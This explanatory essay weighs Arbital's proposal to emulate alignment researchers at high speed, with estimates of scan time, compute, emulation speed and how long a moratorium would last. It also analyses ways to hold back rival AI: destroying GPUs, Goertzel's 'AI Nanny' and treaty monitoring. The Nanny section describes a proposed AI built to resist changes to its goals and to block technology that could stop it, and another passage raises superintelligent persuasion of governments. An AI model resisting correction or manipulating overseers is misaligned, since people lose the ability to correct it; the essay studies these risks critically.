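Arbital says the uploads could do "decades or centuries of unrushed serial research". It matters that the research is serial, because adding people does not speed up a line of thought in which each step depends on the last. Fifty uploads with a century each could follow such a line much further than five thousand people with a year each, although the total amount of labour is the same.

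This requires uploads that can learn. The 2023 dialogue mentions the risk that an upload would resemble the neurology patient H.M., who could not form new memories. Running such an upload 10,000 times faster would only make it forget 10,000 times sooner. The essay suggests that such a "one-minute-human" would be about as useful as a modern language model.

The time experiments take is another limit. If the researchers need to train an AI system to test an idea, and training takes a day on ordinary computers, they will experience a 27-year wait. The plan works best if alignment is mainly a theoretical problem, or one the researchers can mostly solve with small experiments.

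Even with enough time, the researchers might fail, as Arbital concedes. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the chance that they solve alignment before any rival finishes, and let *b* be the chance of a good outcome without them. Assume that success guarantees a good outcome and that failure leaves the world no worse off. Then:

P(good outcome, with the uploads) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

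Δ = *s* × (1 − *b*)

Suppose *b* is 10%. If the researchers have an even chance of succeeding, Δ is 45 percentage points, which is a drastic improvement by most standards. An act can therefore be pivotal even when it is as likely to fail as to succeed. To bring the chance of a good outcome to 90%, and so match Arbital's card, the researchers would need about an 89% chance of succeeding.

djbinder's rough estimate of the benefit is far lower. It applies to worlds where emulations are very valuable for safety and a global moratorium is already in place. In those worlds, djbinder supposes that getting emulations before the moratorium collapses would improve the odds by ten percentage points, and calls the figure "reasonable and generous". With *b* at 10%, that is equivalent to giving the researchers about an 11% chance of success. Ten points would be well worth having. It would also fall in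 the wide gap that Arbital's card examples leave open.

The two estimates assume very different emulation speeds. djbinder expects emulations to run at no more than about five times human speed, so they would gain years rather than the centuries in Arbital's scenario. The most important quantity is how fast the chance of solving alignment rises with time, and neither source offers evidence about it.

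The history of the field gives some reason for doubt. The essay's author thinks alignment researchers have so far failed in two ways. Some avoided working on the ideas that lead to general AI and learned too little. Others worked on those ideas in public and sped up AI development without solving alignment. The author also thinks the problem is too hard for a small group working alone, which is what fifty uploads in a sealed computer would be. They would have much longer than any such group has had, but they would keep the same fifty sets of habits and blind spots for the whole century.

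However, sealing the researchers in solves the other half of the problem. They could study general AI in order to align it, without publishing their work or worrying that a competitor would soon use it.

### Whether the researchers finish before rivals

Running emulated researchers at high speed shortens their research but not the time needed to build the first emulation. djbinder estimates that even with AGI, this would take at least six months and quite possibly more than a year. Rivals would keep working during that time. If the closest rival is four months behind and the first emulation takes a year to build, the developer loses its lead before any emulated researcher starts work, whether the emulations would have run at five times human speed or 10,000 times.

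In Arbital's example the AI has nanotechnology, which might shorten the wait so much that the developer needs a lead of only days or weeks. Without nanotechnology, the developer needs either a lead of a year or more or some way to stop everyone else. One participant in a forum discussion of pivotal acts suggested ways to make uploading work, but called it implausible that a single laboratory would have such a large lead.

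djbinder concludes that the value of emulation lies mostly in a narrow scenario, where a global moratorium lasts long enough for the technology to mature. In a rough calculation, djbinder puts about a 1% probability on a world where emulations are useful in this way and where governments also agree on a moratorium. That figure doesn't cover a moratorium imposed by the first superintelligence, which would not need every government's agreement.

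### Five variants of the proposal

Whether enabling emulation counts as a pivotal act depends heavily on who gets the technology, how fast the emulations run and what happens to other AI projects. The table shows how five variants fare under the strict definition and under the two looser uses of "pivotal act", one for an act that ends the race with rivals and the other for a drastic step that one group takes on its own with powerful AI.

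| Variant | Strict definition | Looser use: ends the race | Looser use: one group's drastic step | What does the pivotal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital's example as written | Yes, if the researchers are likely to succeed before any rival finishes | No, rivals keep working | Yes, but without force | Speed, while only one group has it |
| Emulation technology published to everyone | Probably not, and it could lower the odds | No, every competitor can use it | Partly, since one group decides to publish but everyone acts on it | Nothing, because copying helps all sides |
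| Emulations at near-human speed, with no halt | No, unless the developer is many years ahead | No | Weakly, since one group acts but changes little | Nothing, because copying only adds staff |
| Emulation combined with a halt on other AI | Yes, if the halt lasts until the research is likely to succeed | Yes, because of the halt | Depends on who imposes the halt and how | Mainly restraint |
| Emulation after a rival's superintelligence | No, if that AI already determines the future | No, the race is over | Weakly, since the step comes too late | Nothing |

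Arbital's example differs from the plans that Andrew Critch criticises in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), in which one AI team forcibly shuts down all the others. By "forcibly" he means using methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, such as hacking a competitor and destroying its data. Uploading fifty volunteers does not involve such methods, and whether to use them with the AI the volunteers eventually build would be a later decision.

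Publishing the technology removes the uploads' advantage. The plan selects fifty people who want to solve alignment, whereas a market would select whoever could pay. AI companies would emulate their best engineers, and any who could design a more powerful AI could do it faster as emulations. Publication would also give everyone the brain's learning rules, which brings this variant close to the catastrophe Arbital describes.

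*A world of competing human emulations*, a LessWrong post, takes a more hopeful view of such a world. It considers the worry that a corporation that modifies its emulations recklessly will beat a more careful one, and suggests several ways the careful one could still win. Regulators might close the reckless corporation, or emulations might learn to improve themselves with almost no damage to their values. Or perhaps "a small team of early emulations performs a pivotal act". If the good outcome depends on that last possibility, the pivotal act would be the team's, and publishing the technology would only have made it possible.

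If emulations run at near-human speed, copying them achieves little by itself. Scanning destroys the brain, so a developer that uploads fifty researchers and runs one copy of each ends up with the same number of researchers as before. It can run more copies, but they work in parallel, so they don't get the long stretch of serial thought that Arbital's argument depends on. A thousand extra alignment researchers would be valuable, but they would be joining a large pool of people and AI systems working on the same problem.

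Emulation that arrives after a rival's superintelligence is usually too late to matter, because an AI with good values would make the uploads unnecessary and one with bad values could stop them. The exception is a rival whose superintelligence is also a limited task AI under human control. In that case the outcome may still be open, and the uploads could change what people build next.

For a developer without nanotechnology or a long lead, the strongest version of the plan combines emulation with a halt, but most of the benefit may come from the halt. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a good outcome is 10% with neither, 50% with a halt alone and 70% with both. The halt adds 40 points and emulation adds another 20. The combination is clearly pivotal, but the halt alone would achieve two thirds of the gain.

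The halt also has to last. A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* points out that melting the world's GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from building new ones. Emulation makes the most difference if the halt lasts long enough to build the emulator and do the research, but not long enough for people working at normal speed to finish. A three-month halt would end before the emulator was ready, and a two-century halt would give ordinary researchers so much time that emulated ones might add very little.

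## Whether emulation could arrive soon enough and run fast enough

Whoever carries out the plan has to keep rivals behind for the months it takes to build the first emulation, and then for however long the emulated researchers need to solve alignment. The most detailed estimate of both periods comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the forum memo that supplied several figures above. djbinder, who posted it on 28 April 2026, has a doctorate in physics and works on biosecurity at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

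djbinder took most of the neuroscience from the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, and worked on the text with the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which hold much of the arithmetic. The results are rough, and a factor of two either way should surprise nobody.

### How long the first emulation would take

djbinder assumes that AGI already exists and that it removes every bottleneck that is purely intellectual. Proofreading is a good example. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing, and at that rate a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. AI could probably do all of it. The remaining steps are physical, and they mostly have to happen in order.

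| Stage | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalization | 3–12 months | Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before each round of experiments |
| Mouse validation | 2–4 months | At least one mouse brain to scan, emulate and compare with the animal's behaviour, with a repeat or two when something is wrong |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | Tissue chemistry, and the number of microscopes |

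The low ends of these ranges add up to seven months and the high ends to twenty. djbinder's minimum of six months is possible only if the stages overlap slightly, everything succeeds at the first attempt and the developer spends around $10 billion on equipment. Over twelve months is more realistic.

Functionalization takes longest because of the data it needs. To learn how neurons change, researchers need a great many records, each giving a neuron's type, its starting state, the inputs it received and its state some time later. To make one record, they grow the neuron, stimulate it, kill it with a chemical fixative at a chosen moment and read out its molecules. A richer laboratory can run more of these experiments at once, but it can't make neurons mature faster. In the optimistic case, researchers need only two batches, one to derive the rules and one to check them.

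Nobody knows how many records would be enough. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. djbinder notes that nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has between 100 and 1,000 types. The estimate of 3–12 months is the least certain number in the schedule because it relies on a guess that two to four batches will be enough.

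Researchers could also simulate the molecules instead of growing the cells. One published simulation took roughly 2,400 processor-core hours to cover ten seconds of a single signalling process in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump where a neuron receives a synapse. Learning unfolds over minutes and hours and involves many more processes, so simulation currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per record as an experiment. However, djbinder expects a superintelligence to help most with simulation, since better algorithms make it cheaper but don't make cells grow faster. Researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

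The human scan would probably use expansion microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its normal size, which lets ordinary light microscopes pick out individual synapses. They would cut a brain into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks. Each block takes four or five days to process, mostly spent waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. djbinder thinks the chemistry for a whole brain would take at least several weeks, however much equipment was used.

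Beyond that minimum, the speed depends on how many microscopes the developer has. If engineers can combine the fastest existing optics with the best existing method of preparing tissue, 16,000 microscopes could scan one human brain in a year, and 96,000 could scan it in two months. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable instruments a year, but the design is simple, and faster production is limited mainly by the supply of cameras, lasers and precision stages.

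These figures are for one brain, but Arbital's thought experiment has fifty researchers. Scanning fifty brains would take 800,000 microscope-years, so the 96,000 microscopes that scan one person in two months would need more than eight years to scan all fifty. A developer in a hurry would scan one person, or a handful, and run many copies. The copies would share the same blind spots, which considerably strengthens the worry about fifty people working alone for a century.

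Without AGI, emulation would take much longer. Max Schons, writing in Asimov Press, guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will speed up every step, because the work has dozens of interdependent stages, many of which involve handling tissue. djbinder broadly agrees, and adds that Schons seems to have in mind a generic brain that doesn't learn, which is less than this plan needs.

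### How many chips an emulation needs

The usual unit for AI computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. djbinder estimates that one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with a central estimate of 20,000. djbinder starts from a much higher figure and reduces it in steps.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The simplest program would update every one of them 10,000 times per second of brain time, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 chip can do 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on this kind of work, so the emulation would need about 209,000 of them. This figure excludes the chip's fastest circuits, which handle the dense grids of numbers in AI models and don't help with the brain's sparse, irregular connections. Reading every synapse at each update also means moving 27 billion gigabytes a second,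 so the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. Allowing for this raises the requirement to between 400,000 and a million chips.

Nearly all of that effort is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. A better program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the last signal. djbinder expects this to cut the computing for the whole brain by a factor of 10 to 50. The range is wide partly because nobody has published a test of the method across tens of thousands of chips.

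Memory is then the limit. Even an idle synapse takes up memory, because the computer has to store its strength, its connections and the traces of recent activity that learning depends on. Storing all the synapses takes about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation needs around 40,000 of them just to store the synapses.

djbinder gets from 40,000 down to 20,000 by assuming that the program can delete many of the weakest synapses, and to 10,000 by assuming that it can delete even more. Nobody has validated this in a detailed brain simulation. A project that wants a particular researcher's memory and judgement has good reason not to delete half of that person's synapses, so 40,000 may be the more sensible number for this plan.

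In Asimov Press, Schons also estimates that emulating a human brain would take 20,000 chips, but he assumes the simplest possible neurons and warns that the chips would spend most of their time moving data. The match is a coincidence, because djbinder's estimate is for a much more detailed brain, including one that learns, and relies on efficiency gains that nobody has yet demonstrated at this scale.

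At the central figure, fifty emulations need a million H100-equivalents. djbinder uses a forecast made for the scenario *AI 2027*, which puts the world's stock at 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. Fifty emulations would take up 2.5% of the 2026 total. So enough chips exist, but a developer would have to use a very large share of its own computing. An installation of that size also matters to anyone who has to inspect data centres for forbidden AI.

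Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so one emulation running on 20,000 of them costs $40,000 an hour. Fifty emulations cost $2 million an hour, or about $17.5 billion a year. Even if an emulation thinks five times as fast as a person, an hour's worth of human thinking costs $8,000, forty times the roughly $200 an hour that a senior professional costs.

Cost is unlikely to stop a government or company that believes humanity's survival is at stake. A more troubling problem is that the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. With a million chips each, a rival could run 60,000 or more copies while the developer ran fifty emulated researchers. djbinder concludes that emulations will never compete with purpose-built AI on cognitive work in general, and that any case for them has to rest on tasks that specifically need a human.

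Alignment research may be such a task, if people use emulations because they trust the emulations' motives. djbinder doubts this too, because developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have spent much more effort on testing the model. But the comparison assumes that developers have learned to align and test their AI well, in which case they wouldn't need this plan.

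### Why emulations would run at about five times human speed

An emulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. In each step, every chip updates its share of the neurons, and the chips exchange signals. No chip can start the next step until all of them have finished, because each neuron's next state depends on what the others have just done.

At natural speed, the chips have 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each step. With 20,000 chips, each one holds about 4.3 million neurons and takes around 11 microseconds to update them. At five times natural speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times natural speed, each step must finish within 10 microseconds, which is less than the update alone takes. djbinder therefore puts the limit at around five times natural speed.

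A developer could run the emulation faster by spreading the brain over more chips, since each would have fewer neurons to update. Four times as many chips would cut the update time to just under three microseconds and might allow twenty times natural speed, at four times the cost. But at a hundred times natural speed each step lasts one microsecond, which is about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, and adding chips doesn't shorten that delay.

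At Arbital's figure of 10,000 times natural speed, each step would have to finish within ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light travels three metres in that time, so a signal couldn't cross a data centre and come back. The computer would have to fit in a room and use technology quite unlike today's.

The plan is very different at the two speeds. At 10,000 times human speed, a century of thought takes 3.65 days, and rivals hardly matter once the emulated researchers are running. At five times human speed, it takes 20 years. The fastest existing simulation of a brain with as many neurons as a human's, at Fudan University, would take 12,000 years to simulate that century.

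### Whether a superintelligence could do better

All these limits assume equipment close to today's, but the AI in Arbital's thought experiment has molecular nanotechnology. The obvious reply to djbinder is that a superintelligence would find a faster way to scan a brain and a better machine to run it on.

djbinder is sceptical about scanning. The details that make someone a particular person lie scattered through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, at a scale of about 15 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and most of them come from a lifetime of experience, so no AI could work them out from the person's genes. Methods that work on living brains fall far short. Functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres (millionths of a metre), thousands of times too coarse, and the best optical technique sees about one micrometre but only reaches a millimetre deep. Another idea is to infect every neuron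 in a living brain with a virus that carries a unique strand of DNA, then read the connections by sequencing. Nobody has mapped a whole brain that way, and it doesn't capture the shape or chemistry of the synapses.

These are good reasons to doubt the known alternatives. They are weaker reasons to doubt unknown ones, and djbinder admits to not having tried very hard to think of what a superintelligence might invent, and mentions nanobots only in passing. The difficulty is reaching every synapse, not the quantity of information. A usable description of a brain's wiring comes to about two million gigabytes, which could be read out in a month at less than one gigabyte a second. Machines small enough to move through preserved tissue would be able to reach every synapse, if anyone could build them.

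The case for better computers is stronger. Memory capacity and network delays set the present limits, and both depend on how engineers build and connect chips. A machine designed for this job could keep each synapse's data next to the circuits that use it, as the brain does. Manufacturing the machine would add to the build time unless it could be done alongside functionalization.

Software might also help. Developers often train a small neural network to imitate a large one, which is called distillation, and they could try to distill an emulation in the same way. A 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is about a thousandth of what a detailed biological simulation uses. djbinder thinks a distilled copy could probably reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour. To reproduce how that person's beliefs develop over several years, the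 copy might have to learn from an emulation that has lived through those years, and waiting for that emulation would use up the time distillation was meant to save. A distilled researcher is also closer to the imitation trained on a diary than to a true emulation.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is more hopeful about scanning, even without a superintelligence. It discusses synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. These X-rays pass deep into tissue, which avoids much of the slicing. One researcher estimates that a synchrotron could image a whole human brain in about a year, a mouse brain in a few hours and an organoid in minutes. A year is slower than the scan in djbinder's schedule, so synchrotrons would instead help at the earlier stage of mouse validation, where a team could test and correct its method many times in a week.

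djbinder also considers X-rays and reaches a wildly different figure. One such technique has imaged fixed brain tissue finely enough, but only in pieces tens of micrometres across, and at the rate achieved so far a human brain would take millions of years. That figure extrapolates from one early demonstration, whereas the one-year estimate is a projection for a method that nobody has used on a whole brain. A large improvement is plausible, but a developer shouldn't plan around it yet.

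Another drawback of X-rays is that they can distinguish only a few of the tags used to label proteins, while a visible-light microscope can tell proteins apart by coloured tags. The proteins in a neuron's membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and davidad thinks at least dozens of very different kinds affect how neurons compute. If the size of a synapse turns out to reveal its strength well enough, X-rays will suffice. Otherwise the project will need visible light and enough colours to distinguish the proteins.

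He thinks there is about a 70% chance that these proteins will be an obstacle. He suggests repeatedly washing one set of tags out of the tissue and adding another, or joining several fluorescent molecules into a multicoloured tag that works like a barcode. According to djbinder, existing methods can label up to about twenty kinds of protein through repeated staining, and each extra round of imaging makes the scan slower and more expensive.

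davidad also repeats a standard argument for ignoring most of the brain's other chemistry. People react quickly, so individual neurons must work faster still, and in that time chemicals can travel only the short distance across a synapse. Everything else that matters to thinking must be electrical, and so it must happen at the membranes. The argument works for a thought that lasts a second. It doesn't cover the slow changes behind learning, which depend on which genes are active and which proteins the cell makes.

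One participant in the dialogue asks how long a superintelligence that appeared today would need to build the necessary industry from current tools. Nobody answers, though the schedule depends on the answer. If the AI could make molecular machines within weeks, most of the limits on microscopes and chips would disappear. But the developer would then be trusting a far more powerful AI when the developer has solved only part of alignment.

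### How long a lead or a halt would have to last

djbinder describes the survival of a moratorium with a simple model. Suppose it collapses at a constant rate *h* per month. The chance that it lasts at least *T* months is then:

P(halt lasts *T* months) = e^(−*hT*)

In this model a halt lasts 1/*h* months on average. If *h* is 1/12, the average halt lasts 12 months, and a project that takes 12 months has a 37% chance of finishing in time. If the project takes 24 months, the chance falls to 14%. The average halt therefore needs to be much longer than the project, because when the two are equal, 63% of halts end before the project is finished.

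The model covers only the time needed to build emulations, but the researchers then have to do their work under the same protection. The table adds their research time to a build time of one year.

| Research after the build | Total time | Chance if halts last 1 year on average | Chance if halts last 10 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 37% | 90% |
| A century at 10,000 times human speed | 1 year and 4 days | 36% | 90% |
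| Ten years at 5 times | 3 years | 5% | 74% |
| A century at 20 times | 6 years | 0.2% | 55% |
| A century at 5 times | 21 years | Less than one in a billion | 12% |

At Arbital's speed, almost all the risk that the halt collapses too soon comes from the time spent building the emulations. At five times human speed, most of it comes from the time the emulations spend on research. A century of work would take them 20 years, so a halt that governments expect to hold for a decade will probably collapse before they finish. Halts would have to last about 30 years on average to give them an even chance of finishing.

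The constant rate is a simplifying assumption, and the real rate would probably change. The chips and knowledge needed to build a dangerous AI may become cheaper every year, which would make a halt more fragile over time. But a halt that survives its first two years may have developed working inspections and habits of cooperation. If the rate changes, *hT* is replaced by the sum of the monthly rates. The six-year and 21-year rows are the most sensitive to this, because they assume a constant rate for the longest.

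If there is no halt, the developer needs a lead over its closest rival roughly equal to the time in the "total time" column, counted from the day its AI can start the work. Even the fastest emulations require a lead of about a year, and at five times human speed the developer needs a three-year lead to get just ten years of thought.

The developer could leave itself less to do afterwards by ordering microscopes and growing neurons in advance. But this would reveal its plans, and it would have to guess which equipment its AI would need.

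### Whether early investment would help

Governments and donors could also fund emulation research now, so that less remains to be done after AGI. djbinder thinks this would achieve very little, and estimates that an extra $100 million would bring emulation forward by about nine days.

That number comes from two estimates. If AGI is five years away, the whole field might spend $250 million before it arrives and save one month of later work, and $100 million would account for about 30% of that. If AGI is twenty years away, the field might save three months, but $100 million would be 3% of the spending. djbinder expects the savings to be small because an advanced AI would redo most of the earlier work better. Functionalization is the main bottleneck, and people can't do much of it until they have AI that is nearly that advanced. A field of a few hundred people would also struggle to spend a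 lot of money quickly.

The survival formula then gives the value of arriving Δ months sooner:

Gain in the chance of finishing before a collapse ≈ *h* × Δ × e^(−*hT*)

The gain is small if the halt is very stable, since emulations will arrive in time anyway, or very fragile, since they will be too late regardless. It is largest when *h* equals 1/*T*. With a twelve-month build and nine days saved, the maximum is about 0.9 percentage points, and djbinder uses 0.3 as a more typical value. Multiplying 0.3 points by the 1% chance of a world with useful emulations and an agreed moratorium, and by the ten-point benefit in that world, suggests that spending $100 million would improve humanity's odds by about three in a million. djbinder thinks that is probably not cost-effective, although a first $10 million might be.

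The least reliable of these inputs is the estimate of nine days saved. If early work on the rules of learning saved six months instead, and the collapse rate stayed the same, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 37% to 61%, and the work would be worth about eighty times the original estimate. Nobody can say that this is likely, but hardly anyone is doing the kind of research that might achieve it.

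A possible drawback of early funding is that the same discoveries might help AI companies. djbinder estimates that $100 million of funding would speed up AI by roughly a day, reasoning that neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in deep learning and that emulation would be a small part of neuroscience. Such an average is least useful for judging the danger described earlier, that a single discovery about the cortex could give somebody a much better learning algorithm. djbinder allows for a one-in-five chance per decade of a neuroscience discovery that speeds up AI by five years, and calls this generous.

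The calculation also depends on governments agreeing to a moratorium, which djbinder gives a 10% chance in the worlds where emulations would be useful. A developer planning to use its own superintelligence to impose a halt would have to replace that figure with its chance of success, and also estimate how quickly the halt would collapse.

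## Using the first superintelligence to hold back other AI

Emulation doesn't slow rivals down. Other companies and governments would have about a year to train more capable models before any emulated researcher started work. They would have another two years while the researchers, running at five times human speed, did ten years of thinking. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. At that pace, more than five rivals could destroy the world by the end of those three years.

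He expects this because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so building a dangerous AI takes a smaller share of the world's computing power every year. Even if all the powerful actors held back, weaker ones would build one later. In his view, only a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would remove the deadline.

A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* questioned whether the leader has to stop anyone. A safe AI could protect people instead, for example by deploying vaccines against engineered viruses or promising to shut down any AI that attacks. The commenter later withdrew this objection after noticing that safety takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the careful one. That problem is worse for the emulation plan, because the developer limits its AI to one job while rivals use theirs for everything.

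If the leader has to restrain the others, it could destroy their hardware, set an AI to supervise them, or help governments agree on a halt.

### Destroying other people's hardware

In Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" example, an AI builds tiny machines that spread around the world to find and destroy graphics processors. He doesn't recommend this, partly because the machines would have to operate in a very complicated open environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align.

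The developer also couldn't rehearse the act. AI systems usually learn through a huge number of attempts in a setting where failure does little harm, but people would notice the first failed attempt to burn the world's GPUs. The AI's good behaviour in training would have to carry over to a single real attempt. The developer couldn't give the AI only the ability it needs, either. Yudkowsky compares such a restriction to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that can design machines to hunt for GPUs can also design machines to hunt for something else.

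Andrew Critch lists some forcible methods that need less exotic technology, such as hacking, or demonstrating a powerful weapon and telling competitors to shut down "or else". A less capable AI could probably carry these out, but they leave more rivals able to recover or retaliate.

This kind of restraint is partly reversible and doesn't last by itself, because people can make new chips. The developer could leave its machines in place to destroy new GPUs, but engineers would then try to design processors that the machines don't recognise. Keeping up with the engineers would effectively require a permanent AI supervisor that watches for new designs and adapts to them.

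Burning every GPU would also wreck the emulation plan, which needs a huge number of chips. The AI would have to spare the developer's own data centres or build new ones afterwards. Either way, the developer would own most of the world's working AI hardware, having destroyed everyone else's without asking. Other governments would have little reason to see that as a neutral safety measure.

### A standing supervisor

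Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AI that would keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out how to create a superintelligence that benefits them. This "AI Nanny" would be mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large number of robots. Its fixed goals would include blocking any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, avoiding rapid changes to its own intelligence, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

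Goertzel claims that nobody can halt technological progress, and that causing great destruction takes less and less skill and money. He expects people to become less able to monitor the danger themselves. He thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably turns out well, and he considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable. The emulation plan similarly depends on people being able to make a limited AI safe before they can make an unlimited one safe.

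According to the wiki entry *nanny ai*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel had already answered the stronger objection that a Nanny would be harder to build than a friendly superintelligence. He replied that the Nanny doesn't radically rewrite itself, so its makers avoid the very difficult problem of keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself.

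This is an advantage, but the makers still have to specify the goals correctly. One of Goertzel's rules forbids the Nanny from doing things that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. To follow it, the AI has to predict what billions of people would think about actions they haven't heard of.

The emulation plan could use a simpler supervisor that only blocked rival AI and did nothing about disease or scarcity. But even this task would have no natural end, unlike building an emulator, which is done once the emulator works. The supervisor could always watch more closely or act on weaker suspicions. It would also need to understand people well enough to find those hiding an AI project. Arbital's AI is supposed to be safer partly because it doesn't model human minds in detail, and a supervisor would lose much of that protection.

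A mistake would be hard to undo because the Nanny is designed to resist changes to its goals and to block technology that might stop it. Goertzel would instruct it to stay open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its goals, but he admits that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He writes only "Oops" about the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw shortly after launch, and offers no remedy.

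*First human upload as AI Nanny* argues that a supervisor AI that resembles people would be easier to control than Goertzel's superhuman one. However, the abstract concludes that uploading is lagging behind other AI and that neuromorphic AI is dangerous in itself. The most plausible substitutes for an upload are therefore a functional model of the human mind or a group of people who use narrow AI tools. An uploaded supervisor would in any case arrive too late to protect the emulation plan during the year in which the developer builds the first emulation.

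Goertzel sees two ways to install a Nanny. One party could impose it without permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do today. In both cases the result would be close to a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

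The term "singleton" covers more than dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that acts as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. An AI that only blocked rival projects could be a singleton of the second kind. However, an AI that can overrule every government about AI can probably overrule them about other things, so people would be relying on it never to do so.

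### An agreement among states

The AI could also help governments enforce a halt they have chosen themselves. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch points out that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and who can then help bring in regulation. The developer in the emulation plan would have a particularly strong demonstration, since it would own a working superintelligence.

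An AI could then help with monitoring, for example by searching satellite images and chip sales records for signs of a hidden data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that better monitoring, both by individual countries and through joint verification, has supported nuclear treaties. The AI would report what it finds and governments would decide what to do, so a mistake by the AI would lead to a false accusation or a missed violation but wouldn't automatically destroy anyone's property.

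Using the AI to persuade people is more delicate. Critch counts AI-generated mass media campaigns to shut down competitors as sabotage, even when the competitors close by legal means. A government's signature on the superintelligence's treaty also doesn't mean much if the superintelligence can talk almost anyone into almost anything. The developer could reduce this problem by having the AI produce evidence that others can check and leaving the arguing to humans. This would also let the developer keep the restriction on modelling human minds.

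An agreement is the easiest of these arrangements to reverse, because a government can withdraw. This protects people from a bad agreement, but also means a good one may not last. The table compares all three arrangements.

| | Destroying hardware | Standing supervisor | Agreement among states |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people trust the AI with | Dangerous machines, used once in the open world | Surveillance and force everywhere, for as long as the halt lasts | Accurate reports, and no manipulation |
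| How reversible it is | People can rebuild chips, but can't undo deaths or a war | Hardly at all, unless the AI allows it | Governments can change or leave the agreement |
| Who consents | The developer | The developer, or the governments that install it | The governments that join |
| How it is most likely to fail | The AI causes other damage, or new chips replace the old | The AI misreads its goals | A government refuses, cheats or leaves |

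### How the plan could make a race worse

Critch objects to using AI to shut down other projects by force mainly because planning to do so causes harm long before anyone can carry out the plan. The developer needs staff who will accept a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, which makes other institutions reluctant to work with it. As the team grows, its members also come to distrust one another, because anyone who questions the plan might be about to abandon it. If the team gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the team down.

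The developer can't rely on secrecy, because staff who know the plan leave. Competitors learn that someone intends to destroy their hardware, and may fear for their physical safety if the attack goes wrong. They then take more risks to finish first.

A simple game shows how this might happen. Two developers each decide whether to race. Any advanced AI that either builds has a 60% chance of killing everyone, which both value at −1. If the AI is safe, its maker gains 1 and the other developer gains 0.5. If neither races, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

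The payoffs depend on what the winner does next. If it stops all other projects, the world takes the 60% risk once. If it leaves the loser alone, the loser finishes its own AI and the world takes the risk twice, which leaves a 16% chance of survival.

| A developer's average payoff | If the winner stops the loser | If the winner leaves the loser alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer races | 0 | 0 |
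| It races alone | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Only the other developer races | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Both race | −0.3 | −0.72 |

If winners leave losers alone, a developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If winners stop losers, a developer who expects the other to race does better by racing too, because −0.3 is better than −0.4. Joining the race adds no danger in this version, since only one AI will ever be finished, and it gives the developer an even chance of winning. Both developers would prefer that nobody raced, but they can still end up racing because each fears the other will.

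This result depends on both developers knowing that the risk is 60%. Yudkowsky complains that the leaders of some large AI groups openly disdain all talk of AGI safety. A developer who believes the risk is only 5% would race in either version of the game. When two such developers race and the true risk is 60%, the chance of survival is 16% if the winner leaves the loser alone and 40% if the winner stops the loser. A credible plan to stop rivals can therefore help start a race, but it can also make a race that would have happened anyway less deadly.

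Critch's objection applies much more to the restraint than to the emulation. A developer could announce, without threatening anyone, that it will use its AI to scan volunteers' brains. Critch accepts that humanity should have tools for shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, including weapons that disable hardware without explosives, but he objects to AI developers planning to build them. So his argument would allow the emulation plan if the developer left the restraint to someone else who was willing and able to take it on.

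### Sabotage by other states

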